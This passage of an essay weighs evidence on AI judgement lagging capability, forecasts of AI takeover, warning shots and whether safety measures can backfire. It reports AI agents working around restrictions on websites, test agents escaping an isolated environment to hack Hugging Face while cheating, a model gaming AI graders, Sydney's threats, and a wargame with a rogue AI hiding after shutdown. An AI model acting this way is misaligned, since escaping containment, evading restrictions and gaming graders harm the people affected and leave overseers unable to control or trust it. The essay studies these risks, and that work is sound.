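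A model that guessed at random would score 50% on average, and luck would typically move its score by about five points. Fable 5 was therefore only just above chance, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge in the full paper. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although they were among the best models at general work. But with so few pairs, the test can't reliably rank the models.

The test measures agreement, not success, so this is a less clear case of judgement failing to keep up with ability than it looks. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which work. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time by the same kind of estimate, so this kind of judgement is hard for people too. One commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people, who had about ten minutes per proposal, nor the models had enough time and resources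 to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found signs that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six AI models with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models saw only work from 2025 or earlier. They often chose the same topics as people, but seldom the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals lower than the human papers, and the gap was widest for expected success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared got the lowest ratings. This suggests that the models weren't simply seeing opportunities that people had missed, though experts may also underrate unfamiliar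 ideas.

Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, similarly describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise. The model tended to overrate how new its ideas were, yet most participants said they couldn't have finished the exercise in the time allowed without the model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. That is one commentator's impression, but it matches the pattern Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. They add that such errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as a high score on one kind of test doesn't show that it has broad ability.

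### Will training remove the problem?

One reply to this evidence is that poor judgement is a lack of capability. On this view, a model that can't estimate its own chances of success is less capable than its mathematics scores suggest, and its developers will correct this weakness as they have corrected others. They have a commercial reason to, because an overconfident agent costs its users money. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions when it should have stopped. The company responded by restricting its tests, and it has a strong reason to train Claude not to do this.

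Developers have closed gaps that specialists expected to last. The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people, even after AI could solve the puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra matched and then surpassed people on this measure. The rising Vending-Bench scores and the falling rate of false statements also fit this view.

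The opposing argument is that training needs feedback, and some decisions provide very little. Peter McCluskey made this case in 2023 on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He thinks an early general AI might be better than the US government at influencing public opinion, because it could see what worked. He expects it to be worse at fighting wars, which require beliefs about cause and effect that are hard to test. He compares such an AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources, and his gut feeling is that there is a more than 10% chance that one would try to take over the world too early. He accepts that an AI would learn to judge its abilities well given enough time, but rivals might not allow it that long.

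Human experts depend on feedback in the same way. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are well known for good calibration. People who wait years to learn whether their predictions were right, or who never find out, tend to do much worse.

An agent would need roughly 300 safe attempts in a row to have good evidence that an action's risk of disaster was below 1%. If the risk were exactly 1%, the agent would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a disaster. A company can easily collect that many results for refunds or software updates, but nobody can do so for a war against humanity. Developers would also not want to train an AI to judge its chances in such a war.

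Good judgement might still carry over from common decisions to rare ones. The best human forecasters do well on many different subjects, and an AI could study the records of failed coups and wars without taking part in any. How well this works is uncertain, because the records describe people, not machines. But in the results on research proposals, models that were excellent at checkable work chose poorly when there was no quick way to check. Training could even make judgement worse if it rewards answers that look good to a grader. Zvi thinks Astra has become very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

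Better judgement on average might not prevent a premature attempt either. In titotal's model of competing AI systems, the rashest one acts first, so the system with the worst judgement matters more than the typical one. Older and cheaper models, whose judgement doesn't improve, stay in use after better ones appear.

An agent that gets no feedback could also compensate by recognising this and acting only with a large margin of safety. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became cautious in roughly this way when it started declining work, but only after failures that had each cost it a dollar.

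## What each view implies for forecasts about superhuman AI

If more intelligence brings much more success, the benefits of AI should arrive as quickly as the dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It argues that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of work AI systems can do grows about 25-fold. This is because companies have about 2.5 times as much hardware for running AI each year and get about ten times as much work from each unit of it. If AI's research effort matched humanity's one year and this trend continued, it would be 25 times as large a year later.

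The paper expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. It also imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would happen in late 1925, and people would walk on the moon by the middle of 1929. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. People would get new medicines decades sooner, but governments would have far less time for each decision. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead would be worth as much as a five-year lead is at the usual pace, so the leading company or country might become unbeatable. Anyone who expects high returns to intelligence therefore has reason to worry about the people who control AI as well as AI itself. They should also expect methods that nobody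 has thought of.

If the returns are modest, change should come gradually through firms and institutions, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Cures would also come more slowly. People would have more time to notice and correct problems, but they could still lose control of AI. Growiec and Prettner point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that competition may force firms to let AI make their decisions, so AI systems could end up in charge without trying to seize power.

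If judgement lags behind capability, we should expect visible failures first, some of them severe. The benefits would also be uneven. AI might prove theorems for years before anyone could safely leave it in charge of a company.

One large failure has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were cheating to score well on the test, so the incident is weak evidence about how well AI would judge a bid for power.

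### A small worked forecast

The chance that an AI seizes power and keeps it is the product of three probabilities:

$$P = A \times S \times L$$

A is the chance that some AI makes a serious attempt, S is the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and L is the chance that the AI's rule then lasts. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. Multiplying the middle values gives 50% × 20% × 70%, or 7%. The last two columns show the result when one factor changes and the others keep their middle values.

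| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI makes an attempt (A) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| An attempt succeeds (S) | 2% | 20% | 80% | 0.7% | 28% |
| The AI's rule lasts (L) | 40% | 70% | 95% | 4% | 9.5% |

Halving any factor halves the result, so the factor people disagree about most matters most. That factor is the chance of success, whose range changes the result 40-fold, compared with fourfold for the chance of an attempt and about 2.4-fold for the chance of lasting. Its range is wide because people who disagree about the power of intelligence mostly disagree about this number. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it close to 100% for a superintelligence, while someone who thinks power depends on other people's cooperation might put it at 2% or less. A reader who is almost sure that AI will never want power would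 use a much lower value for the chance of an attempt (A), and then the other two factors hardly matter.

The chance that an AI's rule lasts matters even less for what happens to humans. With the middle values, the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, made up of a 7% chance that the AI's rule lasts and a 3% chance that it later destroys or disables itself. If the AI had already killed everyone, its self-destruction would come too late to help. If people survived its rule, they might regain control, but they would have lost many lives and perhaps the institutions they needed to rebuild. Self-destruction protects people mainly when it happens before an AI succeeds, which in this formula means a lower S.

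Poor judgement can also raise A, because an overconfident AI is more likely to try. Suppose poor judgement raises the chance of an attempt from 50% to 80% and lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 20% to 10%. The chance of a takeover falls from 10% to 8%, but the chance of a failed attempt rises from 40% to 72%. If one failure in ten did as much harm as a takeover, the total chance of disaster would rise from 14% to 15.2%.

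The low value of S also assumes that one failure prevents further attempts. If AI systems made 20 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 33%. Which figure applies depends on whether people respond to the first failure well enough to prevent the rest.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four things that could save humanity: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. For the risk to be below 1% with equal chances, each chance would have to be below about 32%. They conclude that anyone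 who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident in these protections.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he says that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not. He hopes the risk is much lower, because he doesn't expect companies to go that fast. He adds that no such number comes from a quantitative model.

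In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. That figure is much higher, but such an AI might never try to overthrow the government.

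Christiano's forecast depends heavily on high returns to intelligence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and that AI research could speed up similarly. He accepts that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. If those differences matter a lot, AI research would accelerate more slowly than he fears.

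Growiec and Prettner's paper (April 2026 version) describes a middle position, common among economists, that both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are hugely exaggerated. Economists often model AI as automating one task after another, which speeds up growth only to a limited extent. Growiec and Prettner reply that this reasoning fails once AI can do research or all mental work. Gizmodo, covering Christiano's lecture, pointed out that urgency helps AI safety organisations raise money, but thought it would be cynical to stop at that explanation. This incentive may be a reason to examine the forecast carefully, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

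Two forecasters who agree on a single figure, such as 15%, can also disagree about what to do. One might see a 30% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance that it succeeds, while the other sees a 75% chance of an attempt and a 20% chance that it succeeds. The first has more to gain from stronger defences, and the second from training AI not to want power.

### Would people heed a warning?

titotal expects many warning shots if hostile AI is common, because the most overconfident systems attack first. titotal also expects people to react strongly, and points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades. The Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for just as long. If an AI deliberately killed people, titotal thinks, the pressure to restrict the technology would be enormous. People should therefore prepare to defeat weak attacks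 and use each one to win support for stricter rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would use a warning well. On If Anyone Builds It, they compare AI companies with NASA, whose engineers worked out the probable cause of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA could learn from the disaster because its spacecraft almost worked and its engineers understood every part of it. When an AI misbehaves, its developers can retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but they can't trace the cause as NASA's engineers did. Governments may also draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

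Yudkowsky and Soares give COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Some scientists deliberately make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end this work, which continued anyway. They accept that a shock can sometimes lead to drastic action. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for one.

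Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because by definition the worst didn't happen. People can therefore disagree about whether an incident was a narrow escape or proof that there was never much danger. An early attempt at manipulation will probably look clumsy or even funny. When Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened to kill people or report them to the police, people turned its threats into jokes and songs. Engineers fixed the symptoms, and people got used to them. Similarly, staff often ignore repeated near misses before a major industrial accident because nothing terrible has happened yet.

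*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions an event would have to meet to change policy. It would have to happen early enough and be sudden, vivid and surprising. People would have to blame AI and turn against its development, and somebody would need a suitable policy ready. A pandemic made with AI would be vivid, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and people would probably want AI's help in fighting it. Physical damage alone isn't enough either. A 2015 cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. A 2021 attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, but it got far more attention because the company stopped its pipeline and drivers queued for petrol.

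Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that small accidents are likely but unpersuasive as warnings, while very large ones are persuasive but less likely. A convincing warning can also come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which participants, including former officials, faced an AI that had openly rebelled. They shut down servers around the world, but this took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most participants agreed afterwards that it would probably find a way to regain power. The result of such an exercise, though, depends largely on what the players already believe.

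The response to the Hugging Face attack does not fully fit either side's view. OpenAI changed how it tests and protects its agents, the kind of technical repair Gwern would predict. But the hacking incidents of 2026 also led several heads of AI companies to support a slowdown, which few people would have expected from an event that apparently killed nobody.

### *A Climb to Armageddon*

If AI is certain to fail eventually, early failures might be better than late ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The bystander should refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones. By the same argument, safety measures that delay an AI's failure without preventing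 it could make the failure worse.

1. An AI safety failure will happen, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe, namely that we shouldn't add safety measures. They ask readers which premise they would give up.

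A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose AI has a chance h of failing each year until its first failure, and the damage a failure would do is multiplied by g each year. If a failure today would do 1 unit of damage, the expected damage from the first failure is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h(1-h)^{t-1}g^{t} = \frac{hg}{1-g(1-h)}$$

as long as g(1 − h) is less than 1. If the damage grows by half each year and the annual chance of failure is 50%, the expected damage is 3 units. A safety measure that cuts the chance to 40% doubles this to 6 units, although it delays the first failure by only six months on average.

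An optimist can reject the first premise. If the chance of failure halved every year, from 50% to 25% and so on, there would be a 29% chance that AI never failed, and the expected damage would be about 1.6 units. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grew. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, and the last few errors are the hardest to remove. If the annual chance of failure never fell below 1%, the expected damage in this model would have no limit. Real damage may have a limit, however, just as a fall from 2,000 feet is no worse for a climber than a fall from 1,000.

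Another reply is that safety measures could also limit the damage from a failure. A measure that cut the chance of failure to 40% and halved the damage would bring the expected damage back to 3 units. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that harm is much easier to cause than to undo, just as it is easier to throw a stone into a pond than to stop the ripples. But they accept that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab if she fell.

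The strongest objection to the argument is that it counts only the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when we can save only the village. Saving it would mean that the first attack is the larger one, on the town, but we should obviously still save it. They reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that an early one might help to prevent them. The argument therefore works only if people would learn enough from a small disaster to avoid the larger ones, which Gwern, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. If people carried on as before, preventing the small disaster would simply save lives.

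In an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought it assumed its conclusion. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's main safety proposal is to stop building more powerful AI, which is more like asking the climber to come down than handing her chalk.

A weaker version of the worry applies even if failure isn't certain. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argues that safety work speeds up AI development by making AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. If ChatGPT had behaved as badly as Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people easily provoked into saying terrible things, it would have received far less attention. But practical work on real systems is also the easiest way to learn how to make them safe, and Nielsen is torn about whether people should do it. The answer depends on the kind of work, because a method that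 makes a chatbot pleasant to use probably speeds up AI more than one that detects a hidden plan.

### The costs of being wrong

Someone who underestimates the power of AI may fail to prepare for an irreversible disaster. Growiec and Prettner modeled how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction. The planner would pay a lot even if the risk was low, and might give up AI that can do all human work if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero.

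The risk of extinction a planner should accept depends on how much better life with superhuman AI would be. Suppose the planner values the future without it at 100 and extinction at 0. The planner should then accept a risk of up to about 9% if a good future with it is worth 110, and up to 90% if that future is worth 1,000. Growiec and Prettner assume that each increase in wealth adds less to people's welfare than the last and that welfare has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth can't make up for a large risk. Without that limit, the planner might accept a large risk but would still pay a lot to reduce it.

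Needless restraint would also do great harm. If Amodei is right that AI could make biology's main discoveries come ten times as fast, a one-year pause would postpone about nine extra years' worth of progress. Some people would die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have cured, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any other disaster. Restraint might also be dangerous in itself. Christiano, who wants to pause the search for better AI methods, worries that somebody would steal a very powerful system if a company held it back. Nielsen fears that making sure every AI system is safe might require surveillance of everyone.

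Past predictions of disaster give some reason to be cautious about new ones. When Nielsen was growing up, many people thought population growth would soon be catastrophic. Family planning, city life and better farming largely removed the danger, and some people now worry about falling populations. People often mistake not knowing a solution for there being none. But governments solved some predicted problems because they took the warnings seriously, as when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. So a disaster that didn't happen isn't always evidence that the warning was wrong.

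A temporary pause would do much less harm than extinction, and people can end it if the danger turns out to be small. That favours a pause even if the probability of extinction is fairly low, provided that the pause reduces the risk and doesn't become permanent by default. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of superhuman AI.

Overestimating AI can also make people too passive. titotal complains that people who expect a godlike AI hardly plan for a takeover attempt, because they assume they would lose. Humanity could then lose to a clumsy attack that simple defences would have stopped.
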